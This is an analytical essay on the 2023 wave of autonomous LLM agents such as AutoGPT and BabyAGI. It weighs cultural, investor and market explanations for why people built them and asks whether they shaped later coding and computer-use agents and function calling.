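At first (k = 1), removing the person makes the job twice as fast. Once the program is nine times as fast, removing the person makes the job ten times as fast. A company that keeps people in the loop therefore falls further behind one that doesn't each time the software gets faster, as long as the software's decisions are good enough.

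Gwern expects users to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and in 2023 they were. On GAIA, AutoGPT was about as accurate as plain GPT-4 but far slower. Gwern's argument is a good reason to expect agents eventually, and perhaps to invest in them early, but it gives no reason for a customer to choose AutoGPT in April 2023.

The GAIA result is also relevant to Gwern's claim that an agent can always match or beat a tool, because the agent can decline to act when acting would not help. Gwern notes that this assumes an agent with enough data to learn when to stop. AutoGPT had not learned this, and its extra actions often left it with no answer.

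The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, gives a plainer version of the market explanation. According to its page *Aren't AIs just tools?*, AI companies are making their systems act more independently because "it makes business sense" and their users want it. This is a plausible account of companies that sell agents to millions of subscribers, but it does not fit the two men who created AutoGPT and BabyAGI, because they gave their code away.

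### Why people might build agents anyway

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people will make agents anyway "because ML [machine learning] researchers love making things". Neither Richards nor Nakajima was a machine-learning researcher, but many hobby programmers also love making things. This explains why they would build something, but not why so many chose to build agents.

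One possible reason for the wave is that the field has long thought of AI as something that acts. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from their environment and perform actions. To someone who learned this definition, a model that only answers questions can seem incomplete. But the definition is broad enough to cover a thermostat, and it had been in print since the 1990s, so at most it influenced what people tried once they had a suitable model.

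Nakajima told The Cognitive Revolution podcast that a large part of AI is an attempt to map human cognitive processes onto software. When BabyAGI did something differently than he would have, he looked for a change that would make it act more like him. He was interested in whether the program worked the way he did, as well as in the results a customer would have cared about.

The sociology of expectations studies how pictures of this kind spread and affect research. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes the field as the study of how people informally produce and circulate expectations in science and technology. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) devoted a journal editorial to it, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when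 nobody has yet shown that it is useful. They draw on Harro van Lente, in whose view a technological promise can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

All three effects were visible in spring 2023. Richards's claim that his program could "self-improve" drew far more attention than his business demonstration. Karpathy's phrase about the next frontier of prompt engineering pointed developers to a particular kind of program. The name "babyAGI" let people playing with a short script present it as an early step towards general intelligence.

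Brown and Michael also predict that people's expectations will depend on how close they are to the work. The agents' documentation fits this. AutoGPT's developers wrote that they doubted it would do well in complex business situations, and LangChain acknowledged in its guide that the original BabyAGI only simulated executing tasks. The small-business consultant who believed he had a team of tireless agents was much further from the code.

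This theory is both a cultural and a market explanation. Brown and Michael's examples come from biotechnology, where companies use promises to keep investors funding them through years without a product. An expectation can start as shared enthusiasm and begin to drive the market as soon as someone uses it to raise money.

Self-interest can also explain why people give software away, so free software isn't clearly a cultural phenomenon. *Why Users Often Freely Reveal Their Innovations* (von Hippel, 2005) gives examples of profit-seeking people who published their designs. One is Richard Trevithick, who developed a new high-pressure steam engine in 1812 and let Cornish mines use the design without charge. Von Hippel argues that innovators can seldom prevent imitation for long, so they lose little by giving away what others would soon copy, and they may gain a reputation. He cites the economists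 Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, who point out that good public code improves a programmer's standing with peers and can then raise the programmer's value on the job market.

BabyAGI was an extreme case. It had 105 lines of working code, and Nakajima had described the design publicly before releasing it. Copyright would have protected the code but not the idea, which any competent programmer could have implemented in an afternoon. He could hardly have sold BabyAGI, so giving it away is little evidence of whether he hoped to profit in some other way.

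### What the makers wanted

Richards first wanted an agent that would email him the day's AI news, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, a repost of a news article. He then found that existing models were bad at long-term planning and could not refine their approach as they went. He similarly told Vice, in remarks that SiliconANGLE (2023) reprinted, that chatbots were powerful but that their inability to improve their own prompts was a bottleneck. These reasons came from a user's practical problem and did not involve customers or investors.

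He also had a political reason. In a tweet quoted in ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023), he said that AutoGPT could "save humanity from mass job loss caused by automation from closed-source AI". He wrote that if everyone had their own team of autonomous agents, everyone would be "enabled and complete". *The Future of Work*, a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2023), describes the AutoGPT team's aim as an open-source generalist agent that would reduce repetitive work and leave people more room to be creative.

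Richards made these statements after AutoGPT had become famous. Brown and Michael warn that people often revise their memory of earlier expectations to fit what happened later, so earlier records deserve more weight. The most informative is the old name of Richards's repository, "entrepreneur-gpt", which shows that the program was about making money from very early on. Richards may still have written it out of curiosity about whether GPT-4 could thrive in business, without expecting to get rich.

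Nakajima's motives are better documented, because he has talked about them at length. By his count, BabyAGI was project number 70 of about 80, so he probably enjoys building. In dbt Labs' *The rapid experimentation of AI agents*, an interview from about a year after the release, he called himself an investor by day and a builder by night.

But he had also learned that building in public brought him business. During the pandemic he posted about software he was building with no-code tools, partly because he was lonely at home. Founders of no-code companies began contacting him, and other investors sent him their no-code deals. He called this "an awesome hack" in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The same thing happened when he launched a project with NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. AI Engineer describes his "build-in-public investment strategy" as a way to understand new fields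 and meet founders through hands-on experiments.

By March 2023 Nakajima therefore had good reason to expect that a popular AI project would bring him AI companies to invest in. He said that his move into AI was more organic than this suggests. We need not doubt him, but his hobby and his job rewarded the same behaviour, so he could not say exactly how much each contributed to the move.

### The argument for culture

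The argument that culture drove the wave has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Effort on agents surged in spring 2023 while the programs could not reliably do paid work.
2. If the market were the driver, effort would follow demonstrated usefulness.
3. So the market was not the main driver.

There is good evidence of a surge in effort, if effort means time spent building rather than GitHub stars. Tizkova's June survey alone covered 56 agent projects. Tests and trials from 2023 leave little doubt that the programs were unreliable.

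The weak point is the claim that a market would wait for demonstrated usefulness. Markets also pay for expected value. Suppose that a developer spends 16 hours on an agent, values that time at $60 an hour and pays OpenAI $40, for a total of $1,000. If success would be worth $1 million to the developer, the gamble breaks even at odds of one in a thousand:

```
p × V = C
p = $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001
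```

If the developer would also have paid $500 for the fun of it, a chance of one in two thousand is enough. It can therefore make financial sense to try a project that will probably fail. Investors reason similarly about larger sums. In April 2023 Latent Space put LangChain's value at $200 million and the database company Pinecone's at $700 million. These companies sold tools to people building with language models, so investors could profit from a rush of experiments even if most of them failed. Inflection AI, which was working on a commercial assistant, had raised $225 million and was reportedly seeking up to $675 million more, according to Kahn.

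Media that earn money from their audience had even less reason to wait for agents to work reliably. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Nakajima carried advertisements for NetSuite, Omneky and Shopify, and this advertising revenue did not depend on whether BabyAGI could finish a task. Latent Space opened its essay on agents by welcoming 12,000 new listeners. The essay was careful about the risks, but its title called agents the next killer app. A title saying that agents usually got stuck would probably have attracted fewer readers.

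Some people may also have overestimated what agents could do. A user who believed the videos and installed AutoGPT to start a business wanted paying customers, which the program could not find. Such users put in effort because the programs seemed useful, and the demonstrations made the programs seem more useful than they were.

The argument does show that people who pay for finished work were not the main driver of the wave in spring 2023. If they had been, effort should have gone into reliability, and it did not. Culture, investors and the sale of attention remain possible drivers, and the argument gives no reason to favor any one of them.

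The free code and the many stars also don't show that the wave was cultural, since von Hippel's examples show that free code can be good business, and giving a star takes so little effort that it is little evidence of anyone's motives. Nor can we infer a market explanation from the leading demonstrations being about making money, because a demonstration's subject is a poor guide to its maker's motives. An agent told to get rich is entertaining to watch, but so is one told to destroy humanity, which had no commercial purpose.

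### Four cases

Each driver rewards different behaviour, and from this we can work out what it should produce:

| Driver | Who starts | What they build | When they stop | What returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | Hobbyists and researchers | Striking, general programs | When the novelty fades, even if the program works | The same idea, once a better model makes it fun again |
| Paying users | Companies that know their customers | Narrow tools with results a customer can check | When customers stop paying | Whatever has become worth its price |
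| Investors | Founders who need money | Products with a huge possible market | When the money runs out or a better plan appears | Any idea that a new result makes promising |
| Selling attention | People with an audience | Demonstrations, lists and courses | When the audience shrinks | An old idea under a new name |

AutoGPT and BabyAGI began much as the cultural explanation predicts. A game developer created AutoGPT, and an investor built BabyAGI as a weekend project. Both were general programs with vague goals. The public lost interest within weeks, which fits the cultural explanation and the one based on selling attention equally well. AutoGPT's later development fits the investor explanation better. It became a company with $12 million in backing, its profile of Toran Bruce Richards now describes him as chief executive, and its product is a tool for building workflows. By contrast, Nakajima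 did not need BabyAGI to earn anything, and he kept rebuilding it as an experiment.

Coding agents are the best example of agents with paying users. StackBlitz built Bolt.new only after models had become accurate enough, so in this case development followed usefulness. The products have a fairly narrow purpose, and programmers can check the results by running the code. Companies have kept paying for them as their bills have risen.

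Some of that demand comes from managers, however. Stetskov (2026) recounts in *Nobody Remembers the Last Future* that Shopify added AI use to its performance reviews, and that Coinbase gave its engineers a week to start using coding tools and dismissed those who had no good reason for refusing. Spending under such rules reflects what executives believe about the tools. The developers who refused to join METR's experiment if they had to do some of the work without AI provide better evidence, because nobody had ordered them to refuse. Their refusal could also have a cultural cause, since they may just have liked working with agents.

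Neither hobbyist enthusiasm nor customer satisfaction explains consumer computer-use agents. Large companies built them for a market that could in principle include everyone who uses a computer. OpenAI forecast its revenue from agents, so it plainly expected people to pay for them. After ChatGPT agent lost most of its paying users, the company withdrew the product but kept offering browser control in another form. This behavior is consistent with a bet on future customers, but also with a conviction among staff that AI ought to operate computers. Telling the two apart would require internal budgets and memos.

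OpenClaw is the hardest case for a purely commercial explanation. By early 2026 anyone who wanted an agent could buy one from several large companies, yet a free program by one developer, Peter Steinberger, drew a crowd comparable to AutoGPT's. OpenClaw's users had much better models than AutoGPT's, so many may have found it useful. But without figures on how many kept using it, its popularity mainly shows that a general personal agent still appealed to people after the failures of 2023 and the exodus from ChatGPT agent. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. The job is a good example of the career reward that Lerner and Tirole describe, although it came after OpenClaw's success and does not prove that he was looking for one.

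Courses about AI techniques can evidently keep selling after the excitement has passed. On 7 June 2026 Addy Osmani published "Loop Engineering", an essay about writing programs that repeatedly prompt a coding agent. AutoGPT had done something close to this three years earlier. Stetskov found that courses on the subject were on sale by August, although Steinberger and others had been joking since mid-July that it was already out of date. Vanderbilt University's prompt engineering course has enrolled more than 740,000 people and is still open, even though the separate profession it seemed to promise has largely faded. Stetskov competes for the same audience with a newsletter about such fashions, but the dates are easy to check.

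### Culture first, the market later

These cases suggest a compromise in which culture explains why people start building agents and the market explains which agents last. This fits Mowery and Rosenberg's complaint that studies of demand had confused the spread of inventions with their origin. It also fits what Nakajima told dbt Labs in 2024, when he sorted agents into three groups by how autonomous they were. Handcrafted agents followed steps that people had written in advance, and he said the companies selling them were "charging lots of money with low churn", meaning that few customers left. Specialised agents planned their own work within a limited field. They had attracted investors and some trial customers, but he had seen none that impressed him with its reliability. He had seen no fully general agent that was remotely close to reliable.

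A year after BabyAGI, then, the money was in handcrafted agents, the kind least like BabyAGI. Nakajima had a financial interest in saying so, because his example was Wokelo, a research tool made by a company he had invested in. His low opinion of general agents is more credible, since it reflected badly on the project that had made him famous.

The compromise can easily become true by definition. Chidamber and Kon found this fault in the demand-pull studies, which concluded that successful products met users' needs, although a product that didn't could hardly have succeeded. Similarly, if an agent "lasts" only when people keep paying for it, the market explains what lasts by definition. The claim becomes testable if lasting means that people still run the program after two years, whether or not anyone pays.

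With that definition, several findings could refute it. The claim about origins would fail if letters or pitch documents from March 2023 showed that Richards was seeking investment before he released AutoGPT, and that most makers of similar programs were doing the same. It would also fail for coding agents if they began with customers' orders. The claim about survival would fail if volunteers kept a general-purpose agent in wide use for years without revenue, as they have done with other free software and could do with OpenClaw.

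The evidence so far fits the compromise only loosely. Nakajima had a commercial reason to build in public from the start, and the consumer agents of 2025 came from companies rather than hobbyists. Innovations also have no clear starting point. Chidamber and Kon quote a research team whose members were given identical facts about an invention and still disagreed about its origin. BabyAGI's origin could be GPT-4, HustleGPT or Nakajima's long habit of automating his own work.

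### Two thought experiments

If GPT-4 calls had cost a hundred times as much in spring 2023, a 50-step AutoGPT run would have cost $540 to $1,440 instead of $5.40 to $14.40. A developer testing it 100 times would have spent at least $54,000. Hardly anyone pays that much for a hobby, and no known AutoGPT result was worth even one run at that price. Adept, with $415 million, could still have afforded to experiment.

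This overstates the effect on many AutoGPT users, because the April version ran its main loop on GPT-3.5 unless they changed the setting. The experiment works only if the price of every good model rises. The free programs and their imitators would then mostly have disappeared, while the well-funded companies carried on. Cheap calls were therefore necessary for a wave like this one. The experiment cannot show why the hobbyists took part, since a high price would have driven away both those gambling on a small chance of profit and those having fun.

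If there had been no venture capital for agents that spring, but prices had been the usual ones, Richards could still have written AutoGPT, which needed only his time and the money for his OpenAI bill. This assumes that GPT-4 already existed, because OpenAI could not have trained it without investors. People in the HustleGPT experiment would still have followed ChatGPT's business advice, because they were hoping for customers. It is less certain that Nakajima would have built BabyAGI. Without deal flow he would have lost one of his three reasons for building, but he had been making tools for himself long before he had a fund.

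Without investors, the first fortnight would probably have looked much the same, but there would probably have been a smaller crowd by June and far fewer full-time developers by the end of the year. The three investments in AutoGPT, Reworkd and Parcha all followed the rush of April, so they cannot have paid for it, though the hope of such money might have drawn people in. About half of the projects in Tizkova's survey were not open source, and many of those would probably have had no reason to exist without investors. AutoGPT's maintainers would have needed other jobs, and Reworkd's founders would have had to find customers much sooner or stop.

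## Whether the 2023 wave shaped the agents that followed

Coding agents and computer-use agents succeeded after AutoGPT and BabyAGI had lost most of their audience, but that sequence does not prove that the earlier programs led to the later ones. Judging their influence requires asking what would have happened if Richards and Nakajima had worked on something else in March 2023. Perhaps nobody would have built autonomous agents, or companies would have built the same ones later. Agents might also have arrived when they did, but as closed commercial products, with no free code for hobbyists to try.

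### Agents before April 2023

By 2023, researchers had been training programs to use computers for years. In 2017 a group from Stanford and OpenAI published World of Bits, a collection of web tasks, such as filling in a flight-booking form, for agents that click and type. Two of the group, Andrej Karpathy and Jim Fan, reached opposite verdicts on AutoGPT in April 2023.

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) described a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. The model learned from demonstrations by paid contractors. The researchers thanked Beth Barnes, who later led ARC Evals, and Paul Christiano for suggesting the project.

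Investors also backed agents before 2023. In April 2022 the venture firm Greylock announced that it had co-led a $65 million funding round for Adept (Motamedi, 2022, *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*). That September, Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) introduced a model trained to use software through a Chrome extension. A user typed one request, and the model alternated between observing the page and clicking, typing or scrolling until it had finished. Adept's example was a task in Salesforce, a sales program, that would normally take more than ten clicks. Adept's evidence was a set of sped-up videos, so ACT-1 was a demonstration in the same sense as the AutoGPT clips.

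Adept announced another $350 million in funding on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. The two rounds total the $415 million that Kahn contrasted with the free agents a month later. AutoGPT and BabyAGI cannot have attracted any of this money, because neither repository existed yet.

The general idea was public too. In November 2022 John McDonnell argued that the true power of language models would come from letting them act in the world, and New Savanna's *The near future of AI is action driven* (2022) reprinted his remark alongside Adept's forecast. In April 2023 Latent Space wrote that developers had "pretty much reached the full vision" of McDonnell's essay.

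OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) appeared on 23 March, a week before Richards showed AutoGPT. Twelve companies, including Expedia, OpenTable and Slack, had made the first plugins, and OpenAI supplied a web browser and a tool for running Python. OpenAI had therefore built its own scaffold.

Plugins did less than AutoGPT promised. They acted on a user's explicit request, and OpenAI's browser could read pages but not submit forms. AutoGPT added a loop that kept working towards a broad goal, but research groups were also developing loops. Of the 13 projects on the list that Konwinski kept until 19 April, 11 were by people other than Richards and Nakajima, and most of those were older. One was Reflexion, from Northeastern University and MIT, whose agent reflected on its failures and tried again. The Reflexion paper reported success on 97 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a household game. AutoGPT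 later succeeded on 48.5 per cent, but the figures are not directly comparable because Reflexion could retry tasks it had failed.

These projects suggest that agents would very likely have been developed without AutoGPT and BabyAGI. They are weaker evidence about whether the two affected when agents arrived, since a laboratory can have a project for years without turning it into a product.

### The argument from simultaneous invention

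A more general argument is that when several people invent the same thing independently, it would have appeared around that time without any one of them. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled about 150 such cases. Well-known examples are calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed separately, and the telephone, for which Bell and Gray filed nearly simultaneous patent applications. *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (Ogburn, 1922) discussed invention in terms of both mental ability and culture.

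Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases "multiples" and argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are focused on the problem. The eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish is a strong example, because many of his discoveries did not require his genius. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, they remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again without access to his work.

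A list of duplicates has an obvious gap, however, because it leaves out the inventions that nobody duplicated. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed attempts to count both kinds. In one survey of 1,947 academics in 1966, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the chance for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. A study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 found 2.9 per cent. Clancy then asked how long an idea would wait if its discoverer gave up:

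```
chance that nobody else publishes it in 20 years = (1 − yearly chance)^20

yearly chance  3%:   0.97^20 ≈ 0.54
yearly chance 10%:   0.90^20 ≈ 0.12
```

An average idea could therefore stay undiscovered for decades. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years, until the Cold War ended and he gained access to Soviet mathematicians who had worked a lot on similar problems. But the ideas at risk of going undiscovered are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Clancy found that duplication is much more common for ideas that people can see will matter. The most popular group of proteins, for example, attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

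Adept's investors had already put hundreds of millions of dollars into language-model agents, and OpenAI noted in March that many developers were already experimenting with ideas similar to plugins. Given Clancy's evidence, somebody else would probably have written an agent loop fairly soon.

### How independent the makers were

Richards and Nakajima look like a textbook multiple, but they were less independent than Cavendish and his successors, in two ways.

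GPT-4 was a common cause. If OpenAI had released it in September instead of March, both men might have started in September. Their starting so close together is therefore evidence that someone would probably build an agent loop once GPT-4 was available, but not that one would have appeared in 2023 regardless of what OpenAI did. This is consistent with Merton's theory. He thought that separate discoverers were responding to much the same social and intellectual forces, and he counted new tools among the conditions for discovery.

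The makers could also see what other people were posting. Nakajima took his idea from HustleGPT, a prompt that Jackson Fall had posted on 15 March. Richards created the repository once named "entrepreneur-gpt" the next day, so he may have seen the prompt too. If he did, Fall was a second common source, but the timing alone cannot prove it. The number of similar programs that appeared after 30 March is almost useless for this argument, because their developers could have seen the earlier ones. Latent Space described clones, extensions and visual toolkits that developers had built in about two weeks, but copying a famous program does not show that they would have invented it themselves.

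Research papers are better evidence, since they take longer to write than a weekend script. On 30 March, the day of Richards's demonstration, Microsoft researchers posted HuggingGPT, in which ChatGPT plans a task and assigns its parts to other models. A week later a group from Stanford and Google posted a paper on simulated characters that remembered events and planned their days. Neither group had time to copy AutoGPT. Their programs included most of the parts needed for a general assistant that could pursue any goal, though neither program was one.

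In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu tested Merton's theory with citation data. They counted papers as versions of the same discovery if later researchers cited each of them in place of the same earlier work. They concluded that breakthroughs are usually made more than once, but that the duplicates are not independent. The number of duplicates follows a power law, with very many for a few discoveries and few for most. The burst of agent programs in April 2023 resembles one of the discoveries with very many duplicates.

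Even a low rate of independent invention would have filled the gap quickly. Suppose that people who had never heard of AutoGPT or BabyAGI would have released comparable free programs at a steady average rate r:

```
chance of no such program in t weeks = e^(−r × t)

one every 2 weeks, over 8 weeks:     e^(−4)     ≈ 0.02
one every 8 weeks, over 26 weeks:    e^(−3.25)  ≈ 0.04
```

At the higher rate, the chance that nobody would have released one within two months is only 2 per cent. At the lower rate, the chance of a gap lasting half a year is 4 per cent. Both rates are guesses, and the releases by Richards and Nakajima are a poor basis for a better estimate, since we chose that fortnight because of them. But their absence would have delayed free agents by years only if the real rate were far lower than one every eight weeks.

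This applies to the program but not to its fame. Without the claim of self-improvement, Karpathy's post and a name like "babyAGI", someone else's agent loop might have stayed unnoticed on GitHub, as AutoGPT did for its first two weeks.

### Documented influence

The clearest examples of the wave's influence on later work are Agent-LLM, which reused BabyAGI's code, and the companies that grew out of AutoGPT and AgentGPT. These companies would probably not exist in their present form without the wave.

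LangChain's case is more complicated, partly because sources disagree about which project used the other. Kahn wrote that AutoGPT and similar programs connected GPT-4 to LangChain. Latent Space, which had examined the code, said that neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI used it, though BabyAGI had included it at one point. LangChain already had its own agents, and its founder, Harrison Chase, said of them, "This is NOT a new idea, just a reframing". He traced them to ReAct and other research from 2022. The LangChain team built its own version of BabyAGI within two weeks of the release, so the influence is documented, but it amounted to another example in a toolkit that could already run an agent loop.

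AutoGPT also had a small part in how researchers test agents. Craig Swift of AutoGPT was one of six authors of GAIA, a benchmark by Mialon and colleagues that researchers have used to compare agents ever since. The other affiliations were Hugging Face and two research groups at Meta. His coauthors could probably have made a similar test without him, and the author list does not show what he contributed. The study by Yang and colleagues owed more to the wave, since AutoGPT was its subject.

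The wave's effect on investment is harder to assess. Like Sequoia Capital, Nathan Benaich, who backs young AI companies, took notice, telling Kahn that there was "definitely an exciting opportunity here". The wave can fairly be credited with the money AutoGPT and Reworkd raised. Its effect on investment in the whole field is uncertain, because Adept had raised far more before the wave began than these two companies did afterwards.

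People at the large laboratories knew about the programs. Karpathy, then at OpenAI, praised AutoGPT on 2 April. In June, Weng, who also worked there, called AutoGPT, GPT-Engineer and BabyAGI "inspiring examples" in her overview of agents. These comments are the best direct testimony that the wave affected people close to the later products, but neither person said that OpenAI changed its plans because of it. When Eric Simons explained why StackBlitz could build Bolt.new in 2024, he credited better models. Later product announcements don't mention the 2023 programs, but this is only weak evidence against influence, because a company has little reason to credit a hobby project in an announcement.

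### The case of function calling

The most obvious possible link between the 2023 wave and later agents is function calling, which OpenAI released on 13 June 2023, eleven weeks after AutoGPT's demonstration. A developer describes the available functions to the model, including the information each one needs. If a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model can output the name of a weather function and the argument "Boston" in JSON, the format AutoGPT also used. The developer's code runs the function and returns the result. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) says the company trained the models to recognise when a function was needed and to write the request correctly.

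AutoGPT's developers needed this, because much of their code dealt with badly formed replies. On the same day, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 with a context window of about 16,000 tokens, four times the limit that had left some AutoGPT runs with little room for history. OpenAI also advised developers to ask for the user's confirmation before an agent sent an email, posted online or bought anything, which was similar to AutoGPT's default mode.

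The fit is good, but OpenAI had other reasons to make these changes. When it introduced plugins on 23 March, before Richards had shown AutoGPT to anyone, it already planned to let developers use them in applications outside ChatGPT. In June OpenAI presented function calling as a way to make chatbots that use tools "like ChatGPT Plugins", query databases and extract data from text. It said it had learned from the plugin trial how to combine tools and models safely, and did not mention AutoGPT or BabyAGI. The same day, Willison described function calling as effectively an implementation of ReAct, the research method from 2022.

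Function calling therefore came after the wave, but there is no documented sign that the wave caused it. The wave may have sped it up, because thousands of people struggling with badly formed JSON would have been hard for OpenAI to miss. A planning document would help settle this by showing whether OpenAI moved the work forward in April because of the free agents or had already scheduled a June release before the end of March, in which case AutoGPT had little to do with the date.

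### What could have gone differently

The strongest evidence suggests that companies would have built agents even without the 2023 wave. OpenAI and Adept had started working on agents before AutoGPT appeared, and they had their own reasons to continue.

Free agents would probably have arrived within months of GPT-4 even without Richards and Nakajima. The release dates of later commercial agents depended mostly on when companies could train models to handle long tasks, and a burst of public interest two years earlier could not remove that obstacle. The interest could have changed a laboratory's priorities enough to move a release by weeks or months, but outsiders could not detect such a shift from release dates.

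Chance had more influence on how people first encountered agents. Two closed products, Adept's ACT-1 and OpenAI's plugins, had been shown or announced before Richards posted his demonstration. AutoGPT reached more people partly because OpenAI admitted plugin users from a waitlist. Without the free programs, many people would have first used an agent by asking ChatGPT to search for flights through Expedia. They would have seen fewer attempts by agents to start a business or destroy humanity, and developers would have had less code to study.

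They might still have been disappointed. Willison noted on 8 June 2023 that Sam Altman had reportedly said plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning they did not yet meet a need that enough customers had. The source was a blog post that its publisher later withdrew. Willison used OpenAI's browser and code tool every day but had not found a plugin from another company that he kept using. Interest could therefore have cooled in the summer of 2023 even if there had been only closed products.

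OpenAI's access rules probably shaped the wave more than any one hobbyist did. In June 2023 developers still had to join a waitlist for the GPT-4 API, but GPT-3.5, which AutoGPT's April version used by default, was open to anyone who paid. If OpenAI had also kept GPT-3.5 behind a waitlist, most people who tried AutoGPT could not have run it, regardless of who wrote the code.
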